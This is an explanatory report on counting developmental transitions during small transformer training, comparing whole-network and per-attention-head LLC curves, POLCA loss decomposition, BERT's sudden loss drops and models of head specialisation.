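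### What this does to a count

Because the values aren't additive, a component's curve can change even when the component doesn't. In the $u^2v^2$ example, suppose training moves $u$ from 0 to 1 while $v$ stays at 0. The loss stays at 0 throughout, and so does the value for $u$, because $u$ has no effect while $v$ is 0. But the curve for $v$ shows a transition, rising from 0 to 1/2, because moving $v$ would now affect the loss.

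One event can also appear in two component curves. The induction circuit needs both a previous-token head and an induction head. As a crude model, let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of the two heads, and let the loss be $(1-uv)^2$, so that the circuit works perfectly when $uv = 1$. At $u = v = 0$, changing either head alone does not affect the loss, so both component LLCs are 0. Once the circuit has formed at $u = v = 1$, both are 1/2. The whole-network LLC there is also 1/2, rather than 1, because a change in one head's strength can be offset by a change in the other's, keeping $uv$ at 1. The component curves therefore show two rises, although only one circuit formed.

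When components are redundant, the LLC of one can change without changing the whole-network curve. If the loss is $u^2$ and $v$ has no effect, the whole network has an LLC of 1/2. If $v$ then develops the same function as $u$, so that the loss becomes $(u+v)^2$, the LLC for $v$ rises from 0 to 1/2 while the LLC for the whole network stays at 1/2.

The whole-network LLC can also change while the component values stay the same. If the loss changes from $(u+v)^2$ to $u^2+v^2$, a change in one weight can no longer offset a change in the other, and the whole-network LLC doubles from 1/2 to 1. Each component value stays at 1/2. So in principle, either measurement can register a change that the other misses.

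### How a total hides component changes

Even if the values did add up, a total would hide many changes in its parts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume from here on that they do. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of the training step, and describe each change as a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape:

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{h}{1 + e^{-(x-c)/s}}.$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change, $c$ is its midpoint, and $s$ is its width. The curve goes from 10% to 90% of its height over about $4.4s$, and its steepest slope is $h/(4s)$. Real component curves needn't have this shape, but it makes the effects easy to calculate.

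**A rise and a fall cancel.** If one head's value rises by 5 while another's falls by 5 on the same schedule, the total stays flat. They still partly cancel if the fall comes $d$ widths after an equal rise, leaving a temporary bump in the total of height $h\tanh(d/4)$, where $h$ is the size of each change. The bump is only a tenth of $h$ when the delay is 0.4 widths, and 46% of $h$ when it is two widths. A rule applied to perfect measurements would still mark the top of the bump, but noise or smoothing could easily remove it.

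In every run that Wang and colleagues examined, the values for multigram heads began to fall after LM2, but in some runs the whole-network LLC didn't fall. Other parts of the network may have offset the decline, or the component values may not add up to the whole-network value. The curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

**A change in one component can go uncounted when the rest of the network is changing quickly.** This happens because the plateau rule marks a boundary only where the total is nearly flat. In LM2, the whole-network LLC rose by an average of 7.9 per doubling of training time, or 11.4 per unit of $x$. Suppose a component's value falls with a width of 0.2, so that most of the fall happens while the step number grows by a factor of 2.4. To stop a background rise of 11.4 per unit of $x$, the fall would have to be larger than $4 \times 0.2 \times 11.4$, or about 9.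 In LM5, the average rise was only about 1.6 per unit of $x$, so a fall of 1.3 would be enough. The same change in a head could therefore create a boundary late in training but not early on.

An extra rise is even harder to detect with the rule. Adding a rise of any size to a steadily climbing total only makes the total steeper, so it can't create a plateau.

**Rises close in time merge.** Suppose two components rise by the same amount with the same width, and their midpoints are $d$ widths apart. Their total never stops rising, so the slope between them never reaches zero and any boundary there depends on the tolerance. Halfway between the midpoints, the slope of the total, as a multiple of the steepest slope of one rise by itself, is

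$$\frac{2}{\cosh^2(d/4)}.$$

When the rises are close together, the slope of the total has a single peak at this halfway point, and the total looks like one larger rise. The peak splits in two when the midpoints are more than about 2.6 widths apart, because the slope curve of each logistic rise switches from bending downwards to bending upwards $\ln(2+\sqrt3) \approx 1.32$ widths from its midpoint.

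That still doesn't produce a plateau. The slope between the peaks is 1.33 times the steepest slope of a single rise at a separation of 2.6 widths, 0.84 times at 4 widths, and 0.36 times at 6 widths. If the rule requires a slope below a tenth of a single rise's steepest slope, then $\cosh^2(d/4)$ must exceed 20, which requires a separation $d$ of about 8.7 widths.

Since $x$ is a logarithm, these distances correspond to ratios between step numbers.

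| Width $s$ | One rise, from 10% to 90% | Midpoints for two peaks in the slope | Midpoints for a plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Step number × 1.6 | × 1.3 | × 2.4 |
| 0.2 | × 2.4 | × 1.7 | × 5.7 |
| 0.4 | × 5.8 | × 2.9 | × 33 |

If one head's rise had its midpoint at step 3,000 and a width of 0.2, a second head's equal rise would have its own peak in the slope only if its midpoint came after about step 5,100. For a plateau to appear between the two, the second midpoint would have to come after about step 17,000. If both rises had a width of 0.4, the plateau would require a second midpoint after step 98,000, but the language model's training ended at step 50,000. Unequal rises must be farther apart, because the tail of the larger one hides the smaller. If the later rise is a fifth as large as the earlier one, it must come about 4.8 widths later just to have its own peak in the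 slope. Smoothing the curve before counting widens every rise, which increases all these distances.

When two equal rises are between 2.6 and 8.7 widths apart, the whole-network curve contains evidence of both, but the plateau rule doesn't count the boundary between them. Counting peaks in the curve's slope could identify both rises without component measurements, although the slope is more sensitive to noise than the curve itself. At separations below 2.6 widths, this method would also find only one. Separate component curves distinguish rises in different components, however close in time they are. They don't help when one head changes twice in quick succession, because both changes appear in the same curve and can merge.

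## What sixteen attention heads show in a small transformer

In a 2025 paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, Wang and colleagues studied the same training run that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. Because both studies used the same network, any difference between their accounts comes from what they measured and where in the network they measured it.

Wang and colleagues estimated a refined LLC for each of the sixteen heads throughout training, using ordinary text, code from GitHub, and the predictions of a one-layer transformer. They then used other methods to test what the curves suggested, mainly disabling heads and measuring how strongly one head's output feeds into another.

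### How the curves separate

The sixteen curves look much alike early in training, then separate. Heads of the same type end up with curves of similar height and shape that peak and dip at similar times. Wang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a head's wrLLC rises while the head specialises rapidly, then falls during a period of refinement.

In the second layer, a head's final wrLLC is related to how much the head has memorised. To measure memorisation, researchers disabled each head in turn, took the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most in a sample of 100,000 passages, and counted the distinct memorised sequences among them. Multigram heads with more of these sequences tended to have a higher wrLLC. The induction heads and a head that closes brackets, which all follow short rules, had lower values. Both results are what we would expect if the wrLLC counts bits.

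However, the final heights alone are not enough to identify the heads. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without the whole curves.

Wang and colleagues grouped the heads using four standard clustering algorithms, which sort curves by similarity into a chosen number of groups. They ran the algorithms separately on the eight heads of each layer. The input for each head was its curve on ordinary text joined to its curve on code, with no information about what the head does.

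In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. A random choice of two heads out of eight would pick the induction heads one time in 28. The test is fair because Hoogland and colleagues had already identified the induction heads from their attention patterns. With four groups, the six multigram heads split into three pairs. One pairs 1:5, which closes brackets and quotation marks, with 1:3, which completes constructions such as "neither … nor". This is weak evidence that the pairs reflect function, because random pairing would put those two heads together one time in five, and the other two pairs don't correspond to any obvious difference in function.

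The groups match the head types less closely in the first layer. With two groups, multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads, and the other four multigram heads form the second group. With three groups, either the current-token head or 0:0 splits off, depending on the algorithm, so the three groups do not correspond to the three head types. The next head to separate is 0:7. The two exceptions, 0:0 and 0:7, both changed function during training.

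Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the results, because the usual scores for choosing it worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. The clustering is good evidence that induction heads develop differently from multigram heads, but weaker evidence for any finer division.

### Two induction heads, formed thousands of steps apart

Induction heads form in LM4. This model has two of them, 1:6 and 1:7, and they didn't form together.

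Wang and colleagues noticed this in the heads' curves on code, which contains many induction patterns because programmers repeat variable names and bits of syntax. Each head's curve rises, bends and reaches a peak. The bend and the peak come several thousand steps later for head 1:6 than for head 1:7, which is a large part of the 8,500 steps that LM4 lasts.

To check the order, they measured the in-context learning score throughout training with each of the two induction heads disabled in turn. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, and it drops when the model gets better at using earlier text. With one head disabled, any drop had to come mostly from the other. The score dropped at about the time of 1:7's peak on code when 1:6 was disabled, and at about the time of 1:6's peak when 1:7 was disabled. The delay also appears in the model's predictions, so it is hard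 to dismiss as noise in the LLC estimates.

They also let both heads' weights move at once. The resulting curve has its critical point at the end of the drop in the intact model's score. The same stretch of training therefore shows two critical points when the heads are measured separately and one when they are measured as a pair. The whole-network curve is even less likely to show two, because rises close together in time can merge in a total.

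The two heads also came to do somewhat different work. Their final wrLLCs are nearly identical on ordinary text, but 1:6's is clearly higher on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then disabled each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most, which for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters. This supports treating the heads as two separate developments, although both depend on the previous-token heads in the first layer.

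Wang and colleagues also computed the trace of the Hessian, the total curvature of the loss, for each head's weights, but the results were less clear. Head 1:7 stands out because its trace peaks late, while 1:6 has two peaks and looks rather like a multigram head. The researchers could not tell whether the second peak was a real change, the end of a noisy plateau or an artefact. The Hessian therefore doesn't confirm the order. The evidence for the order comes from the curves on code and the tests with disabled heads, two quite different measurements that agree.

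### Heads that change function

Wang and colleagues repeated their head-disabling procedure at step 8,500, the end of LM3, and found that several heads were not yet doing what their final labels suggest.

At step 8,500, head 0:0 spread its attention over the single-space tokens throughout the earlier text, which no other head is reported to have done. By the end of training it had largely stopped doing this and was an ordinary multigram head that tended towards prepositional phrases such as "by email". The function of the attention to spaces is unknown.

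The increase in loss from disabling 0:0 gives a rough idea of when the change happened. For much of training, this increase was substantially larger than for the other first-layer multigram heads, and it followed a different course over time. It settled at a level comparable with theirs only in LM5. Wang and colleagues got the same general picture whether they replaced the head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on some other passage. The wrLLC is less helpful. Its curve for 0:0 separates from those of the other multigram heads during LM1 to LM3, possibly because of the spaces, but its overall shape is close to theirs, so someone who looked only at the LLC could easily have missed this change.

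Some of head 0:0's work also moved to another head. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 in the second layer did this instead, though it showed no sign of doing so earlier. Head 0:0 then helped only when "ago" finished a word, as in "Santiago".

Head 0:7 first helped the model complete short memorised sequences. At step 8,500, disabling it most harmed predictions of word fragments in "Fitzgerald", "transactions" and "transformation". It also helped the model finish the word "than" in comparisons where "more" had appeared earlier. By the end of training, the word fragments were no longer among the tokens it affected most, and head 1:1 had taken over the comparisons. Head 0:7 now mattered mainly for closing brackets and quotation marks.

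The final label for 0:7 relies partly on human judgment. An automatic classifier recognised bracket patterns in 23.4% of the tokens most affected by disabling the head, compared with 98% for 1:5. When Wang and colleagues read the remaining tokens, they found many brackets and quotation marks that the classifier had missed, along with similar cases such as capitalised text set off by several spaces on each side. They also noticed that 0:7 spreads its attention more widely than 1:5, which attends mostly to the opening bracket. This was one hint that 0:7 doesn't close brackets by itself.

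The two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, also started out memorising simple sequences and later changed function. The five-stage account already includes this change, because Hoogland and colleagues tracked the growth of previous-token attention over LM3 and LM4.

These before-and-after comparisons use only steps 8,500 and 50,000, so they establish that a head's function changed but can't show whether the change was abrupt or gradual. A head could also have had a third function in between. The ablation scores narrow the date of the change a little for 0:0, and the best evidence about timing for 0:7 comes from its connections with other heads.

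Attention heads also change function in other models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve language models. Function-vector heads compute a compact encoding of the task that a few worked examples in the text demonstrate. Many of these heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, a head's first function may sometimes be a step towards its last, and a monitor that recorded only the arrival of induction heads would miss the later change.

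### First-layer heads that begin to support the second layer

The most elaborate case study concerns the five multigram heads in the first layer and the six in the second. A transformer can predict pairs of neighbouring tokens without any attention heads, and a single head is enough for some three-token patterns with a gap. Longer or more complicated patterns may depend on coordination between heads in both layers. Wang and colleagues expected this coordination to begin around LM3, because that is when the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model. They also thought it might displace simpler patterns the heads had already learned.

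To test this, they used the refined LLC that takes a one-layer transformer's predictions as its reference, so it covers only simple patterns. Early in training, this measure was close to the ordinary wrLLC. The two began to diverge around LM3, and the share of complexity devoted to simple patterns shrank for every head. During LM3, the measure started falling for the multigram heads in the first layer while it rose for heads in the second. It fell for the second-layer heads only in LM5, and by much less.

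Much of this is easy to explain. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads all helped with simple sequences at step 8,500 and then took on other functions, so their values should fall. The values for the first-layer multigram heads fell by a similar amount, which was surprising because disabling these heads harms multigram predictions throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that they had switched from predicting simple multigrams on their own to passing information to multigram heads in the second layer.

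Brackets gave them a way to test the idea, because 1:5 specialises in closing them and 0:7 had started to affect the same tokens. They wrote synthetic sentences with parentheses and confirmed that disabling 1:5 sharply increased the loss on the closing ones. They then used path patching, a technique that isolates one route through the network:

1. Run the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save what 1:5 outputs in this damaged run.
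2. Run the intact model on the same sentence, but substitute the saved output for the normal output of 1:5.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact model.

Any increase comes from information that the first-layer multigram heads normally supply to 1:5. Their other contributions are untouched in the second run.

For nested parentheses, where one pair sits inside another, the substitution increased the loss, and the effect appeared when the first-layer heads seemed to be changing function. For a single pair, the substitution did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. This makes sense if 1:5 can find one opening parenthesis by itself but needs help to tell which of several is still open, although the experiment doesn't identify what information passes between the heads. It also doesn't show how much each first-layer head contributes, because Wang and colleagues disabled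 all five together.

Another source of evidence is the network's weights. A head's attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from each earlier position. The K-composition score measures how strongly a second-layer head's keys depend on what a first-layer head writes:

$$\frac{\lVert MW\rVert_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that turns what the first head reads into what it writes, and $M$ is the matrix that the second head uses to compare queries with keys. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if nothing the first head writes affects the second head's keys, and it can't exceed 1. If the two matrices had unrelated random orientations, the score would be about 0.06, since the model represents each position by 256 numbers and $1/\sqrt{256}$ is 1/16.

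The scores between the first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and began to rise in LM4. All five first-layer heads followed this pattern, and each head's scores with the six second-layer heads moved closely together. Over the same period, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads started to decline. The heads were forming two groups with stronger connections inside each. Wang and colleagues call the group of multigram heads the multigram circuit.

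The Hessian traces are roughly consistent with this. The traces for the first-layer multigram heads share a peak around the end of LM2 or LM3, close to the turning point in the heads' K-composition scores. The trace estimate uses second derivatives at one setting of the weights, while the LLC estimate uses losses at many nearby settings, so the two estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

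The evidence for the circuit is stronger than for any other change in the multigram heads, because it comes from the LLC, the weights and the model's predictions. The circuit's date is less exact, because the LLC measure begins to turn during LM3 and the K-composition scores begin to rise in LM4. The change starts near the boundary at step 8,500 and continues for some time. The whole-network curve also has a boundary there, but the five-stage account associates it with induction, so the two developments may share a boundary.

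Composition between the current-token head, 0:5, and the same second-layer heads follows a different course. It rises steeply towards the end of LM4 and falls just as steeply early in LM5. The harm to performance from disabling 0:5 begins to increase near the end of LM2, peaks during LM4 and then declines. Both measures suggest that the network temporarily relied more on this head.

### Three more training runs

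Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times with different random seeds. Each run produced one current-token head. The original run and one of the new runs also produced two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two runs produced one of each. The remaining heads in each run appeared to be multigram heads.

The positions of the heads also differ between runs. The induction head is 1:0 in one run and 1:6 in another, while the third run has induction heads at 1:1 and 1:3. Someone monitoring training therefore can't know beforehand which head to watch for induction.

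The shapes of the curves are quite similar across training runs. Wang and colleagues classified the heads of the new runs by their curves, using the groups that one of their clustering algorithms had found in the original run. This method classified most heads correctly. The exceptions were in the first layer, where it mistook a previous-token head for a current-token head in one run and failed to identify the current-token head in another.

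So the types of head recur between runs, but the number of changes may differ. A model with only one induction head can't have two that form at different times, and that alone would lower its count by one. Wang and colleagues report the histories of individual heads, such as the attention to spaces in 0:0, only for the original run. Nobody knows whether some head in each of the other runs goes through a similar phase.

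The studies also appear to conflict over LM3, the stage in which the whole-network LLC falls. Wang and colleagues found no such stage in some of their runs, while Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of theirs. Chance could explain the difference, but not easily. If half of all runs lacked LM3, the probability that four runs would all show it is one in sixteen.

A difference in method seems more likely. The two groups used different estimator settings, and the dip in LM3 is small enough for that to matter. They may also have meant different things by the absence of a stage. Wang and colleagues describe LM3 as a period when the LLC decreases. Hoogland and colleagues' rule also marks boundaries where the LLC levels off, so it could mark one in a run where the LLC never falls. Applying one estimator and one rule to all the runs would settle the question.

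The multigram heads' wrLLCs fall after LM2 in every run, so on this point the head curves are more consistent than the whole-network curve. Someone comparing runs by their whole-network stages would conclude that some had skipped a step, even though in those runs the multigram heads' wrLLCs began to fall at the usual time.

### Changing only the text

The head curves differ from the whole-network curve in which weights move, and some also use different text. To isolate the effect of the text, Wang and colleagues let all the weights move and changed only the data. They tried general text from the Pile and Wikipedia, simple children's stories, scientific abstracts in four subjects, several human languages that use the Latin alphabet, and several programming languages.

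Most of these texts only shifted the original curve up or down. The abstracts fell in a plausible order, with mathematics highest, followed by computer science, physics and economics. On the scientific texts, the fall in LM3 was deeper than usual and lasted into LM4. But the coarse stages remained, so measuring the whole network on more kinds of text mostly gives the same few stages. This is evidence against the idea that any finer measurement will reveal more transitions.

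The whole-network curve on GitHub code is an exception, with a different shape that accentuates the development of induction. Wang and colleagues predicted that multigram heads would have lower values on code than on ordinary text, since many memorised English phrases are rare in code, and that induction heads would have higher values. The head curves matched both predictions in the second layer. This suggests that the whole-network curve differs because memorised phrases contribute less on code, so induction makes up a larger share.

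Comparing the model with a simpler network has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues used the predictions of a model with no attention layers as the reference, the stage in which the network learns bigrams stood out. When they used those of a one-layer model, the stage in which it learns multigrams stood out. Both were among the original five stages, so the new references made known stages clearer without adding to the count.

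Measuring heads separately therefore revealed most of the extra changes in this run. The choice of text still mattered in one important case, because the delay between 1:7 and 1:6 appeared in the heads' curves on code. Measuring only the whole network on code would have shown the growth of induction more clearly, but still as the growth of one ability.

### A count of the documented changes

Wang and colleagues publish curves and case studies but don't count transitions. The count in this table was made for this report, and it is a minimum. It includes a change if they describe it in words, locate it in a particular head or group of heads, and support it with evidence other than an LLC curve. It excludes changes already in the five-stage account and combines changes that may well be parts of the same process.

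| Period | Change in the five-stage account | Further change documented in the heads | Support besides the LLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | Learns which token tends to follow which | – | – |
| LM2 | Learns to use position and common short sequences | – | – |
| LM3 | Previous-token heads start to form | – | – |
| From about the start of LM4 | – | First-layer multigram heads begin to support those in the second layer | Path patching; K-composition scores |
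| LM4 | Induction heads form | A second induction head forms several thousand steps after the first | In-context learning score with one head disabled |
| Late LM4 to early LM5 | – | The current-token head's connection with second-layer multigram heads strengthens and then weakens | Composition scores; cost of disabling the head |
| Between step 8,500 and the end | – | Head 0:0 stops attending to spaces | Attention patterns; cost of disabling the head |

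The whole-network curve divides the run into five stages. Four of them have an identified change, and the heads add at least four more, for a total of at least eight.

Several choices keep the total down. The change in 0:7 from word fragments to brackets and the transfer of "ago" to the second layer both count as part of the first-layer heads' move to a supporting role. The strengthening and weakening of the current-token head's connection count as one change. The table omits the change in which 0:0 began attending to spaces, because nobody has dated it. It also omits a bump in the importance of 1:3 at the end of LM2, which appeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with zero but not with either of the other replacements.

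The evidence is stronger for some of the four additions than for others. For the second induction head and the multigram circuit, it includes direct tests of the model's predictions at many points in training. The evidence for head 0:0 depends more on comparing two points in training, and the evidence for the current-token head involves a connection whose purpose is unknown. A stricter reader could accept only the first two additions and count six.

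Hoogland and colleagues got five by applying a fixed rule to one curve, whereas the eight come from cases that researchers chose to investigate and write up. Most of the multigram heads have no published history. Wang and colleagues don't report applying the plateau rule to the sixteen head curves. If the rule marked just one boundary in each curve, the count would be sixteen, although many of those boundaries could belong to heads that changed together in one event.

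## Other fine-grained measurements of training

The extra changes in the sixteen heads first appeared in curves of the refined LLC, so that estimator could have partly produced them. Other researchers have divided training into smaller pieces without using the LLC. If their methods also find changes that a whole-network curve misses, the larger count is less likely to be a product of one technique.

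### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

The closest parallel is POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025). They argue that networks make sudden advances throughout training and that averaging hides most of them in the loss curve.

POLCA avoids the averaging by following the loss on each example separately and dividing every change in that loss among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of weight changes, such as raising one weight by 0.6 while lowering another by 0.8. Most directions involve weights throughout the network, across heads and layers.

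Following each example isn't enough, because one token can require several skills. To write the tens digit of 347 + 238, a model must add 4 and 3 and also carry a 1 from the units. If it learns these skills at different times, the loss on that digit falls twice, and the digit resembles neither those that need only the first skill nor those that need only the second. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope that each skill depends on movement in its own direction. The procedure is this:

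1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the training loss curves most steeply. (This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian.) Leave out the directions already chosen, so that each new one is at right angles to the rest.
2. For each short interval of training, estimate how much the movement of the weights along each direction changed the loss on each example.
3. Add up these changes over time. The result is one curve per example and direction, called the projected loss.
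4. Drop any direction in which the average projected loss rises over the whole run, since the weights are probably just swinging back and forth along it. In the remaining directions, drop the examples whose own projected loss rises.
5. Within each direction, group the curves by shape, using a clustering algorithm that can leave unusual curves out.
6. Look at what the examples in each group have in common.

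The main term in step 2 is

$$\langle b, \nabla \ell_x(w_t)\rangle \; \langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle.$$

Here $b$ is a unit vector. The first factor is the slope of the loss on example $x$ along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$ during the interval. POLCA adds a correction for curvature.

As an invented illustration, suppose the weights move 0.1 along $b_1$ and 0.2 along $b_2$.

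| Example | Slope along $b_1$ | Slope along $b_2$ | Change due to $b_1$ | Change due to $b_2$ | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum with a carry | −1 | −2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Sum without a carry | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The average is the same for both directions, but the separate entries show that movement along $b_1$ helped both sums equally, while movement along $b_2$ helped one a lot and harmed the other.

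### Learning to carry

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights, which they trained for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers. They computed a new direction every 200 steps, 50 in all, and tracked the loss on the 5,000 digits in the answers to 1,250 held-out sums. The interval between loss recordings is 20 steps in the main text but 5 in the paper's list of settings. For each direction, they dropped the digits whose projected loss rose, an average of 2,361, so any one direction seems to matter for only about half of the digits.

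Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that largely matched the places in the answer: thousands, hundreds, tens and units. At most 51% of the digits in any group needed a carry, which is close to chance. If the numbers are random, a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5% of the time. POLCA's first direction separated out the thousands digit, and its second produced a group in which 90% of the digits needed a carry. The best group in any direction reached 97%.

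They then asked how many groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, by which time the overall loss curve had gone flat. They call these breakthroughs hidden. For a curve $f$, they take the moment $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

with $\Delta$ set to 100 steps. This is the sharpest upward bend in the curve. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these moments over its members comes after step 1,000.

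| How they divided the loss | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By example only | 51.4% | 0% |
| By example and individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| By example and random direction | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, with the checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 94.8% | 30.7% |
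| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The second row used the 50 weights with the largest final values. A weight is much smaller than a head, yet dividing the loss this way revealed almost no late breakthroughs. So the number of transitions found depends on which pieces are measured, not just on how small they are. Random directions separated the carries quite well but also showed few late breakthroughs, which is evidence that POLCA's 35.5% isn't mostly noise in the curves.

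The 35.5% is a share of groups, and Kangaslahti and colleagues don't convert it into a number of transitions. That would be difficult because every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, so the rule assigns exactly one breakthrough to each curve, even if the curve changes gradually or drops twice. The rule also sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. The paper describes the bend as the start of a breakthrough, but on a falling curve the formula as printed finds the end, where the curve bends upwards. A drop that began before step 1,000 and levelled off afterwards could therefore count as hidden.

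One skill can also produce several groups. The three groups with the highest shares of carries (97%, 95% and 90%) came from three different directions, so a count of groups would include learning to carry at least three times. The experiment is good evidence that this network continued to make distinct advances after its loss curve had flattened, but it doesn't show how many.

### Grammar in a Wikipedia model

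The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million weights, trained for 14,000 steps on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss on 12,600 tokens every 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and dropped four because their average projected loss rose. In the other 26, they looked for groups with a simple grammatical description, meaning that one or two parts of speech accounted for at least 70% of the words at some position near the predicted token. They found at least one such group in 22 directions, then refined the descriptions by reading the ten most typical examples of each group.

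In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This group's projected loss dropped suddenly while its ordinary loss fell smoothly. Along another direction, when the projected loss of one group fell, that of a second group tended to rise. One of these groups contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Their changes would partly cancel in an average, just as a rise in one head can cancel a fall in another.

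Grouping the tokens by ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. So the results for the larger model match those for the arithmetic model, but the evidence is weaker. For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues show example curves but don't report what share of groups had late breakthroughs. The figure of 22 is the number of directions with a group that is easy to describe, and some of those groups may have improved gradually. A group can also fairly easily have a simple description by chance, because a few parts of speech make up so much of ordinary text.

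POLCA has been tried only on small models. It needs frequent checkpoints and repeated Hessian calculations, both of which become expensive as models grow.

### Two steps inside one drop in the loss

The idea that one visible breakthrough can contain several is older than POLCA. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They investigated what BERT learns during a window of 20,000 to 30,000 steps in which its loss falls steeply.

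They used two measures. The first was an internal measure of how accurately the grammatical links in a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its object, could be reconstructed from the heads' attention patterns. The second was a behavioural test of whether the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They dated the start of each improvement with the same bend formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues later used. The formula works as intended here because both scores rise.

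Attention to grammatical links jumped at the start of the drop in the loss and soon levelled off. The loss kept falling, and performance on the grammar test then began to rise sharply. One drop in the loss therefore contained two steps, in the same order in all three training runs. A measure of the complexity of the model's internal representations fell before the first step, rose between the two, and then fell again. The rule can find only one break per measure, so the two measures were bound to give two dates, but the consistent difference between those dates is informative.

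Chen and colleagues then trained BERT with a penalty on attention between grammatically linked words. Neither step clearly appeared, and the model never became good at the harder grammar. This suggests the second step depends on the first. But the loss now had a break at about training step 6,000, earlier than the drop in normal training. They think the model was learning some alternative strategy that attention to grammar normally crowds out.

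The penalised run revealed a third possible transition, but it doesn't show that normal training contains a hidden version of it. The competition between strategies had lasting effects. A model whose penalty was removed after 3,000 steps later outperformed normally trained BERT, although the advantage was no longer statistically significant with longer training. The worst time to remove the penalty was during the early break.

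### Why heads would separate one after another

The BERT study and POLCA show that finer measurements can reveal more steps. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve to give a mathematical reason to expect such steps in attention heads.

Each input is a list of random noise vectors, one of which also contains a signal that the network has to pick out. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions, in proportions that vary between inputs. The network is a single layer of attention heads, and its output is the average of the heads' outputs.

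At the start, every head has almost no alignment with any hidden direction. Training first pushes all of them towards the average signal, since this helps on most inputs. This shared phase is short. The heads then have to separate to learn the remaining directions, but nearly identical heads receive nearly identical updates. Only small random differences between them can start the separation. With vectors of $D$ numbers, these differences begin at a size of about $D^{-1/2}$. If they grow exponentially at some rate $r$, they reach a size of about 1 when

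$$D^{-1/2}e^{r\tau}=1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=\frac{\ln D}{2r}.$$

$\tau$ is training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. In a simulation with $D = 10{,}000$ and two heads, the shared phase took about 1 unit of time and the heads separated after about 10. The delay grows slowly with $D$, which would have to be 100 million for the delay to double. Its exact length varies between runs because it depends on the random starting weights.

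When there are several directions to learn, heads specialise one after another, in an order that depends on the structure of the signal. The curves of the sixteen heads show a similar pattern, since they look alike early in training and then separate. But the theory covers only one layer and a very artificial task, so it can't explain an induction circuit, in which heads in different layers depend on each other.

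Sagitova and colleagues use equations that describe smooth curves with fast and slow periods. They don't count transitions, but their result is relevant to how a count might grow with network size. The data determines how many things there are to learn, and extra heads may be redundant, so a network with ten times as many heads needn't have ten times as many specialisation events.

Heads also separate in a network that sorts lists. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) measured the LLC of the whole network. The network has only one layer and two heads, so they could also inspect what each head did. They trained it on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and found three stages. In the first hundred steps, the network learned to sort and the LLC rose. Then came a plateau, during which the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers.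 Finally, the heads divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell.

Training on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers (2.2 on average instead of 4.7) added a fourth stage. One head copied fewer and fewer numbers until it stopped copying and began to lower the scores of numbers that the other head copied. The model approached this stage gradually, but the LLC had a minimum where the new behaviour began.

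Urdshals and Urdshals chose the boundaries by eye, using several measures together. They say that a rule based only on peaks and troughs would have missed the plateau with overlapping heads, reducing the counts to two and three. Looking at the heads therefore added one stage, in which little changed. The heads' specialisation was visible in the whole-network LLC, unlike in the sixteen-head model, perhaps because so small a network has few other changes to obscure it. But specialisation can't be the only cause of the fall in the LLC, because the LLC also fell slightly in a version with one head, which had no other head to divide the task with.

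### A small model with one transition

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a single transition in a model that learned to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. The model has eight layers with six heads each and 3.6 million weights, about as many as the model with sixteen heads. If a model like this really had only one transition, the larger counts elsewhere would look suspicious.

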